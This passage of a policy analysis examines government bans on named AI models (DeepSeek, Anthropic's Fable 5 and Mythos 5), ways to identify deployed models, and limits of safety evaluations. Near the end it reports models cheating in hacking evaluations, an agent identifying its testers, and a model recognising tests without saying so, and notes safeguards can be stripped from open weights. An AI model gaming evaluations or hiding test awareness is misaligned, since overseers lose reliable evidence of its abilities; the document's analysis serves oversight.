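None of the three clearly requires approval before a model's weights are published, even though the case for prior approval is strongest in the economic models when a release cannot be undone. The US framework departs furthest from this reasoning, because it exempts open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw, and reviews models that a developer can. This is partly defensible because open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so reviewing closed models may give the government early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. But the warning is useful only if the government can act on it before someone publishes the weights, and the framework gives it no way to do that.

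## Governments that ban named AI models

A government that lets companies release AI models without approval can still ban particular ones afterwards. In June 2026, for example, the United States restricted two models made by Anthropic, and in July it ordered its civilian agencies to remove everything made by DeepSeek. It has not banned Chinese open-weight models in general, even though many American companies use them.

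### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek runs its models on servers in China, which most users reach through its chatbot app, and also publishes the models' weights. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated July 24, 2026, covers both the hosted models and the published weights. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove those they already have or request an exception. The purchasing ban extends to agencies' lists of approved products, so the order works partly by removing DeepSeek from existing allowlists.

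DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council to assess the risks that technology suppliers pose to the government. According to the official rule on the council, a senior official from the White House budget office chairs it, and its members include DHS, the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council can only recommend a ban. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that the Director of National Intelligence then decides whether to issue one for intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense for defense agencies and DHS for civilian ones. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to respond, and can challenge an order in a federal appeals court, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).

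This procedure protects suppliers more than most denylists do, but it has produced few bans. The first, against the Swiss software company Acronis, came in 2025, more than six years after the act became law.

Because authority is divided, one order also cannot cover the whole government. The DHS order does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems. A law passed in December 2025 restricts DeepSeek on such systems in the intelligence agencies, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a provision of this kind that bars "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service". An agency that ran downloaded DeepSeek weights inside another program might not be using that application. DHS avoided this problem by also banning "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations",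 but that wording has other problems.

### Products built with DeepSeek

DHS did not make clear what "developed using" means. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which quotes a longer news report, points out that the phrase could cover only products that send requests to a DeepSeek model, or it could cover any app whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. The second reading would be almost impossible to enforce, because finished code does not normally show which model helped write it. It would also do little for security, since the app would have no ongoing connection to DeepSeek.

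Some cases fall between these two. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. The order probably still covers R1 1776, because most of what the model learned came from DeepSeek. It is less clear whether the order covers a small model trained only on DeepSeek's answers.

An agency can also use DeepSeek without knowing it. Services such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway pass a customer's requests on to models from many developers, and Slashdot notes that these services may choose the model themselves. If an agency buys software connected to such a gateway, an American model could handle one request and a DeepSeek model the next. The agency can prevent this by restricting which models the gateway may choose, in effect using a small allowlist to comply with a denylist.

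### Whether the reasons fit the ban

DHS was mainly concerned about the data DeepSeek collects. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where intelligence agencies have broad legal authority to access companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts, and the questions officials type into its chatbot could reveal what the government is working on. DHS added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited outside research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

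These are good reasons to keep government work off DeepSeek's own service, but most of them do not apply when an agency runs the weights on its own servers, because its questions never reach China. Flaws in a phone app are not evidence about the weights either. The remaining concern is that the model itself may contain malware or hidden behavior. DHS raised this possibility but did not cite a case where anyone had found either.

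The broad ban is still defensible for the government's own systems. An agency that gives up DeepSeek can use another model, so it loses only the difference in benefit between the two, whereas the error-cost example counted the whole benefit of a safe model as lost when a regulator rejects it. A start-up would lose more under the same ban if it had chosen DeepSeek because it could not afford the alternatives. The order does not apply to private companies' own use of DeepSeek, although it affects those that sell software to agencies, as TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* points out.

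### Exceptions and late publication

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product has 60 days to ask for an exception or more time to comply. It needs a "compelling justification", such as the effect on mission-critical work, and should describe any other steps it could take to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, decides. Until the products are removed, DHS encourages but does not require agencies to monitor their network traffic and watch for unusual activity.

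The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) had warned that exceptions to such restrictions could become a bottleneck. According to FDD (2025), cuts to the federal workforce had left a "severe shortage" of staff with AI expertise, who would be needed both to identify risky systems and to judge requests for exceptions. With a denylist, the government doesn't have to review every model, but it must still do some of that work each time an agency asks for an exception.

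The order is dated July 24, but DHS did not make it public until October 19, 87 days later by the count in EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). The Federal Register published it the next day. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days for requesting exceptions, but if they ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a software company that relied on public notices could not have known until October that it needed to replace a model or ask a government customer to seek an exception. The listing for the Acronis order, reproduced by Crowell & Moring, also appears to date that order well before its publication, to July 11, 2025, more than two months before it was published on September 15.

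### Earlier bans on DeepSeek

Many governments had restricted DeepSeek much sooner, mostly on their own equipment. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it widely known, on January 20, 2025.

| Date | Who acted | What they restricted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Texas | Use on state government devices |
| February 2025 | New York and Virginia | Use on state government devices |
| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries | Access from government computers |
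| By March 2025 | Bureaus of the US Commerce Department | Apps and websites on government devices |
| December 2025 | US Congress | Use on intelligence agencies' national security systems |
| July 2026 | DHS | Purchase and use by civilian agencies |

Texas was the first state to act against DeepSeek, on January 31, 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes an executive order, evidently Virginia's, that also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone using the state's wireless networks. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed also banning other Chinese AI models from state devices. The news agency Yonhap reported that the South Korean ministries were worried about user data collection and possible leaks. Australia and Taiwan also banned DeepSeek from government use in early 2025, and Italy's privacy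 regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

These bans were quick partly because they required little. An administrator can block an app and a website in an afternoon. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* quotes a Commerce Department email telling staff not to download or view any DeepSeek app or website. Such a block does not affect American products that contain a DeepSeek model. The DHS order tried to cover those products about 18 months after Texas acted.

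A ban on a product can also be temporary. The US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024 because it might send congressional data to cloud services that the House had not approved. According to TechSpot, the House announced in September 2025 that it would introduce Copilot with added legal and data protections. Microsoft could fix the problem that led to the ban, but DeepSeek would remain subject to Chinese law even if it repaired its iPhone app.

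### The 18-day ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's order of June 12, 2026 named two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, instead of the developer. It barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic shut both down for everyone until the government lifted the restriction on June 30. The government used export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

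Anthropic could not easily separate Americans from other users. An online service can reasonably guess a customer's country from a billing address, but not their citizenship. Many customers are also organizations. A hospital in Ohio, for example, would have had to keep its foreign nurses from using a program that its American nurses used, and Anthropic would have had to trust the hospital to do so. A company facing penalties for a single mistake has good reason to cut off everyone. Regulators who write an entry that depends on who the user is therefore need to know whether the developer can identify its users.

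The government did not publish the order, so its reasons are uncertain. The most likely reason is concern about hacking ability, which the president's June 2 order had made the test for whether a model was covered.

There appears to be no public estimate of what the shutdown cost. If each model stays useful for ten months, as in the earlier example, 18 days is about 6% of its useful life. That is much less than the loss from a permanent false rejection, and only slightly more than the loss from GPT-5.6's 12-day limited release. But an interruption does more damage per day than a delay before launch, because customers have already built products on the model. They may also start paying for a second supplier in case of another ban, and that cost continues after the first ban ends.

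The ban's benefits are even harder to measure. Eighteen days could have given officials time to test the models or Anthropic time to improve its safeguards, but it was too short to keep the ability to hack from spreading. According to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A ban on a hosted model can therefore give some time to repair vulnerable software, but 18 days is only about an eighth of those five months.

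The clearest effect may have been on OpenAI, which agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the ban was still in force.

### Speed and proportion

| | DeepSeek order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it named | A developer and its affiliates | Two models |
| Who had to stop using them | Federal civilian agencies | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice |
| Publication | 88 days after its date | Not published |
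| The developer's next model | Covered at once | Needs a new order |
| Duration | No end date reported | 18 days |

The government could act quickly against Anthropic because the company is American and runs the models on its own servers. It needed to instruct only one company, which could switch the models off centrally. Nobody can centrally switch off copies of DeepSeek's published weights, so each agency has to search its own systems for them.

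Politics also affected the speed. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. By June 17, 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic, the government still had not added them because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). A listing would not have removed DeepSeek's models from use, because the Entity List restricts what American companies may sell to a listed company. Zhipu is on the list, and anyone can still download its models. But the delay shows that officials can agree that a company is a security risk and still leave it off a list for unrelated reasons.

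On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026), Axios pointed out that this label is usually for foreign adversaries and that DeepSeek did not have it. Axios also argued that penalizing Anthropic would create an opening for cheaper and less regulated foreign models. A judge later struck down the blacklisting.

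The June order probably strengthened that incentive, especially abroad. A German company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight could reasonably decide to use downloaded weights next time, since no government can switch them off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It is unknown how many customers changed suppliers for this reason, but a denylist for hosted models makes models that cannot be recalled more attractive.

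The DeepSeek order was the more proportionate of the two bans, despite its vague wording. It mainly burdened agencies that could choose other models, and DeepSeek had a right to respond. The Anthropic order cut off far more people on less public evidence. Its one advantage was that the government could reverse it quickly, and did.

### Why Chinese open-weight models remain legal

The DeepSeek order left agencies free to replace DeepSeek with a model from another Chinese developer, unless some other rule prevented it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, has proposed a No Adversarial AI Act that would keep all models from foreign adversaries off federal systems (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). The act would ban a category based on origin, as the FCC did with routers, instead of a named developer. It would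 still apply only to the government.

American businesses are the larger users. The House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's committee spent seven months investigating them, starting in April 2026, and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, in ways that are often hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as capable as the best American models. The committees also concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

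This last finding probably best explains why there is no general ban. Such a ban would raise costs for many American companies at once, and small ones would have the most trouble paying for a replacement. The committees' recommendations fall under five headings, none of which is a general ban. The first is building an American alternative, and the others are finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalizing the illicit copying of American models, and setting lasting rules with allies.

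The committees compare Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment, and fear that the models will become just as embedded and as costly to remove. They expect the models to be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because people can download a model once, alter it, rename it and put it inside other products. They also say that replacing a model can take months.

The adoption of Chinese AI models resembles that of Huawei equipment. In both cases, Congress warned about the product while it was spreading, and smaller buyers had the strongest reason to ignore the warning. Removing Huawei equipment cost far more than the government first estimated, so it makes sense to learn how widely companies use Chinese models before deciding whether to ban them.

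But a downloaded model gives its developer less power than network equipment gives its manufacturer. Carriers depend on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, which the manufacturer could also use for sabotage. A company that runs a model on its own servers needs nothing further from the developer, and the developer cannot change that copy. The committees warn that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change would mainly affect future models. A company could keep using its current model while it looked for a replacement, so a sudden cutoff would disrupt it less than if it relied on a service hosted on Chinese servers.

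The committees' security argument is stronger. They found that a Chinese model's behavior can differ from an American one's in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. A hidden flaw would matter more as companies let models handle customer records and carry out tasks on their own.

The committees also argue against assuming that Chinese models are still safely six months behind American ones in areas such as hacking. Their main example is the Zhipu model, which matched Mythos Preview after five months, a gap only slightly shorter than six. It may be more worrying that, by the committees' estimate, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's published model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

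No ban on use by American companies would prevent that danger. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Three South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers more than a year and a half earlier. Their ban protected government data from DeepSeek but could not stop a criminal from downloading the model. A denylist of models mostly restricts people who obey the law, so it works better against risks to a model's users than against attacks by those users.

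### Warnings and disclosure

The government has also warned the public about Chinese developers without banning their products. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from leading American models, which the agencies called malicious distillation. They said the companies had collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from millions of exchanges with the models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The House committees add that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to do this.

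A ban on using the resulting models would punish the copying only indirectly. Most of the companies' income from American users may come from paid services, so a ban on free downloads would take little money from them. American developers can respond more directly by checking who opens accounts and blocking unusual patterns of requests. The DHS order against DeepSeek does not cite the advisory, and its stated reasons concern the security of government systems.

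Distillation also complicates any list that covers derivatives. If an entry for an American model includes every model trained on its outputs, it could cover a Chinese model whose developer presents it as independent work. An entry for DeepSeek could likewise cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers. A regulator would have to decide how much training on another model's outputs makes a new model a derivative.

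Disclosure is a more modest alternative to a general ban, and it fits the committees' recommendation to find out which models are running. The government could require software sellers to name the models in their products without restricting which ones they use. Many sellers could do this cheaply because they know which models they have installed or which services they pay for. Customers could then decide whether to accept a Chinese model, and officials could estimate the cost of a ban before imposing one. However, disclosure would not remove any dangerous model from use, and it would work only if sellers knew which models they were using and reported them truthfully. A company that bought a renamed model from a supplier could unknowingly report the wrong one.

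## Experiments on recognising a listed model

A seller's report of which models its product contains is only useful if someone can check it. Allowlists and denylists both depend on an inspector being able to tell which model is running. Researchers have tested several ways to identify a model, and the results depend heavily on whether the inspector can examine the weights or can only send the model questions.

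### Exact copies and altered ones

A hash identifies an exact copy with little computation and almost no errors. But changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash, and comparing the two hashes does not show how large the change was. Many changes are harmless. For example, a company may compress a model or save it in another file format, and the result behaves almost exactly like the original.

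Modified copies are a smaller problem for an allowlist of exact versions, because any file whose hash is not on the list is unapproved. Under a denylist, a hash that matches no entry shows only that the file isn't an exact copy of a banned one. In both cases the inspector needs the file, which a hosted service does not normally provide.

### Comparing two sets of weights

An inspector who has the weights of two models can test whether they share an ancestor. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used the fact that developers set a model's weights at random before training. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units, and training changes their weights. But if someone trains an existing model further, the 500th unit in a layer usually still resembles the 500th unit in the same layer of the original.

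The test compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other and pairs the most similar ones. It then measures how often the paired units are in the same position. If the two models started from separate random weights, the pairing is random, so the inspector can calculate the exact probability of getting such a good match by chance. Finally, the test combines the results from all the layers.

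Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama, each with about seven billion parameters. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all of them, with an extremely small probability of a chance match in each case. It also worked on a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used in its original training. The inspector can also choose the rate of false alarms. If a match counts as proof only when the probability of its arising by chance is at most one in a million, the test will wrongly link about one in a million unrelated pairs.

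That guarantee does not hold if someone has changed the model's design or deliberately disguised its weights. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that gives no exact probabilities but separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It also recognised related models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers of one Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. The researchers describe the opponent they simulated as only "somewhat strong", so a determined one might disguise a model more effectively.

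A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Models that different companies fine-tuned from the same original are also related, so a model could match a banned one because both came from an original that nobody has banned. But the test counts a distilled model as independent of the model it was distilled from, because it starts from its own random weights. A regulator worried about distillation would need other evidence, such as the account records that American developers keep.

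### Evidence in a model's answers

An inspector who cannot get the weights needs a more careful method than comparing two models' answers to the same questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of Code Llama, which Meta trained from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, looked in a suspect model for traces of the order of the original model's training data. Models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no trace of the order. The inspector takes a sample of the original model's training texts, estimates the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether the later texts have higher probabilities.

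Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training makes the trace of the original training order harder to find. After OLMo's developers had trained one model on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers needed 256 million tokens of queries to detect it, compared with the five million they used for ordinary fine-tuned versions.

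The test also turned up a mislabeled model, though nobody had a reason to lie about it. The documentation for one commonly used version of Pythia describes it as trained on data without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that its developers trained it on the data with duplicates.

The main obstacle for a regulator is that the test requires the original model's training data in the order it was used. A regulator with an allowlist could demand this from every applicant, perhaps only for part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A foreign developer on a denylist has no reason to provide it.

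Planted fingerprints also need the developer's cooperation. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to give a particular unusual answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later send it to a suspect model and look for the answer. The results vary widely by method:

- *EverTracer* (2025) fine-tuned fingerprinted models on sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One earlier type of fingerprint disappeared almost completely, and another disappeared from some models.
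- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that nearly all its fingerprints survived three rounds of fine-tuning in models with three and seven billion parameters, though slightly fewer survived in a much smaller one.
- *FPEdit* (2025) reported that its fingerprints almost always survived compression but faded as more of another model was merged in.
- *CTCC* (2025) got no false alarms from 5,000 ordinary prompts, compared with rates of 2.4% and up to 10% for two earlier methods.

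Most of these figures come from researchers testing their own method, and the worst ones are for methods they hoped to replace. The fine-tuning was also light, and companies that build products on open-weight models may train them far more heavily.

A regulator could avoid relying on cooperation by looking for prompts to which a model already gives distinctive answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing these prompts. If the model strongly prefers one answer, its descendants will probably keep it, but unrelated models may give it too, which causes false alarms. Few unrelated models will match a whole set of answers that the model barely prefers, but further training can easily change those answers, so the test can miss real descendants.

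### Whether a service runs the model it advertises

A hosted service can run a different model from the one it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the main possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a fine-tuned version or a different model altogether. The usual motive is to save money, but a company could also do this to pass off an unapproved model as an approved one.

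Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. They checked 24 model offerings from three of these services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven failed the check, including two sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked more like a small open-weight model from China.

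Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on six services they set up, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, wrongly flagged an honest service about 5% of the time and missed a substitution about 19% of the time.

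Even a 3% false alarm rate is high when cheating is rare. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 services, ten of which secretly run a banned model. At LLMmap's error rates, the inspector would catch nine or ten of those but also accuse about 30 honest services, so about three quarters of the accusations would be wrong. The tool is good enough for choosing which services to investigate, but not for justifying a penalty by itself. The real error rates could also be higher, because the experiment covered only three substitutions, and a tool that looks for the closest known model may misidentify one that is missing from its database.

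Honest services also differ from each other, because each has its own configuration and hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested whether these differences cause false alarms, using 26 honest services that each ran one of two open-weight models. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% for every service. When services swapped the model in only a tenth of their responses, the method detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

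Closed models are harder to audit from outside. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many methods require access that customers and outside auditors don't have, since they typically see only the ordinary user interface. A service can also switch models after passing a test, so an inspector would have to keep testing.

### Cursor's Composer 2

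In March 2026 the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a programming model for its tool Cursor. The announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer discovered this within hours by inspecting the traffic from Cursor's software, which contained the model's identifier in plain text. The developer did not use a statistical test, and a company that wanted to hide the connection could have changed the identifier.

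Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company compared possible base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor then trained Kimi further on a large amount of data, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on realistic programming tasks. This training changed all of the model's weights. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much as Moonshot's.

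Whether a list covers Composer 2 depends on what the list names and how it treats derivatives:

| Rule | Is Composer 2 allowed? |
|---|---|
| Denylist naming Moonshot | Yes, unless the entry extends to products that other companies build on Moonshot's models |
| Denylist naming Kimi K2.5 | Yes, unless the entry covers derivatives |
| Denylist of Chinese models, judged by who made the final version | Yes |
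| Denylist of Chinese models, judged by ancestry | No |
| Allowlist approving one exact version of Kimi K2.5 | No, until Cursor gets its own approval |
| Allowlist approving Kimi K2.5 and its derivatives | Yes, without any review of Cursor's changes |

A ban on Moonshot might also affect Composer 2 through a commercial partnership. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the American hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". A rule against doing business with Moonshot could affect that arrangement even if it did not cover the model. If the government issued an order against Moonshot similar to the DeepSeek order, the clause on third-party products would probably cover Composer 2.

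Origin is the least clear of the three. The US ban on foreign robots exempts those made in the United States with more than 65% domestic content by cost. If a regulator applied the same percentage to computing power, Composer 2 would count as American, at about 75%. Its successor, Composer 2.5, would clear the threshold more easily. Cursor started from the same version of Kimi but accounted for 85% of the total computing power, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. Yet both models descend from a Chinese one and could have inherited flaws from it. In research reported by Townsend (2026) in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, the technology company Cisco also concluded that country-of-origin labels can hide a model's ancestry and inherited behavior.

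An inspector with the weights of both Composer 2 and Kimi could probably confirm the connection between them, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Cursor's training was also much heavier, relative to the original, than any that Zhu and colleagues tested, and Kimi has a different design from the Llama models. Kimi's weights are public, but the inspector would need legal authority to obtain Cursor's.

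### When a derivative counts as the same model

How a company wants its model classified depends on the type of list. If Kimi were on a denylist, Cursor would want to argue that its training had produced a new model, but if Kimi were on an allowlist, Cursor would want to argue that Composer 2 was still Kimi and needed no separate approval. As with the generic wording in trade promises, a broad definition of "derivative" suits a denylist and a narrow one suits an allowlist, so a single definition would serve one of them badly.

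A threshold based on the amount of further training would not reliably show whether a modified model is still dangerous. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a hidden flaw may remain even after extensive training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use such a threshold to decide who is responsible for a modified model. They generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Composer 2 is far above that level.

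McKernon and colleagues proposed that their registry should group models into families and record the computing power used in retraining. These records would help a regulator trace a model's descendants, but would not determine which descendants an entry covers.

A better approach starts from the reason for the listing. If a government bans a model because it may contain hidden behavior, it should presume that the ban covers derivatives, because the behavior may survive further training. If the concern is hacking ability, the government should test each derivative, since further training could have increased or reduced that ability. If the concern is that user data goes to China, a model's ancestry matters little compared with who runs it and where. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of a Chinese model on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence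 on Chinese AI* (2026).

### The burden on inspectors

A denylist agency has to search many deployed models for descendants that nobody has labeled. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash alone told investigators it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS adds that DoorDash and Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so payment records would not reveal this use. An agency that found a suspicious model would have to compare it with every model on the denylist, usually without help from either developer.

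Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it is "ultimately impossible" to ban Chinese open models because anyone can download the weights, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. He is right about secret use, but companies with lawyers and large customers may comply even when inspectors would have trouble catching them. No law requires Cursor to phase out Chinese open-weight models, but it has already told Congress that it will explore doing so (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

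Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees recommended a standard for recording a model's origins and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If the law required such a list, a false declaration would be easier to punish than a failure to disclose a model when no rule requires it.

An allowlist regulator can make applicants prove which model they have. It can require the weights or their hash, the names of any base models, a planted fingerprint and part of the training order. It can also require a hosted service to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed record of what it has loaded. The inspector could then compare the hash in that record with the approved one, which is much more reliable than identifying the model from its answers. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research on this approach.

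But these requirements cover only companies that apply for approval. Of the 17 shadow services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 had already closed. Such sellers could easily ignore an allowlist too. Under an allowlist, an inspector who finds one only has to show that it offers a model without approval, which is less than a denylist would require. But sellers are just as hard to find under either list, and neither gives inspectors a practical way to see what people run privately on their own computers.

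## Experiments on what safety tests can show

Once inspectors can tell which model is running, officials still have to decide which models belong on the list. They rely mainly on safety evaluations. These are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, so they suit denylists better than allowlists.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts. That one success was enough for the testers to conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given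 it a way in.

The testers also tried K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But these failures are weaker evidence of what K3 can't do than its one success in the network attack is of what it can. If K3 had a one in ten chance of completing that attack on each attempt, all ten attempts would still fail about 35% of the time.

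### The rule of three

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance equals 5%. When n is large, this is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 41 it could be about 7%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an evaluator would need three million clean trials.

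A failure rate of 1% matters more for attacks than for accidents, because attackers can try again. Someone who makes 300 attempts at an attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also covers only situations like the ones sampled. K3's 41 flaws were all in one piece of software, so the result is weak evidence of how well K3 could attack a bank's payment system. Attackers also look for situations that evaluators missed, rather than choosing them at random.

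A model that passes is still less likely to be dangerous than an untested one. Suppose evaluators catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, as in the error-cost example. If 1% of all models are dangerous, only about 0.2% of those that pass are dangerous. But if half of the most capable models are dangerous, about 17% of the ones that pass are still dangerous. The same test therefore gives much less reassurance about the most capable models, for which reassurance is most needed.

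Evidence that a model is dangerous can also be weak. The simulated network had no active defenders, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators have to review what a model did before treating a high score as proof of skill.

### Abilities that testers miss

Small changes in how evaluators question a model can change its score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), it used the developer's prompt for mathematics problems, which only told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

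Larger differences can come from how much computing power the evaluator lets the model use. Standard tests cap it, and in mid-2026 AISI found that raising the cap changed both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve. Earlier that year, AISI and the company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking. Evaluators can at least check whether the score is still rising at the highest budget, which would mean they have not found the model's limit.

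Refusals can hide ability as well. CAISI therefore tested the American models' abilities with outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models. A criminal who removes such trained refusals from GLM-5.2 might find it more capable than CAISI measured.

Apart from cheating, these problems mostly make a model look weaker than it is. A regulator can therefore rely on a properly checked finding of danger for longer than on a finding of safety, which may be outdated as soon as someone discovers a better method.

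### Models that notice a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Models can learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated test system. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

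Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so. Anthropic could look for this unspoken awareness in the model's internal activity, but an outside evaluator who can only send the model questions cannot. An allowlist regulator would therefore have reason to demand deeper access from applicants.

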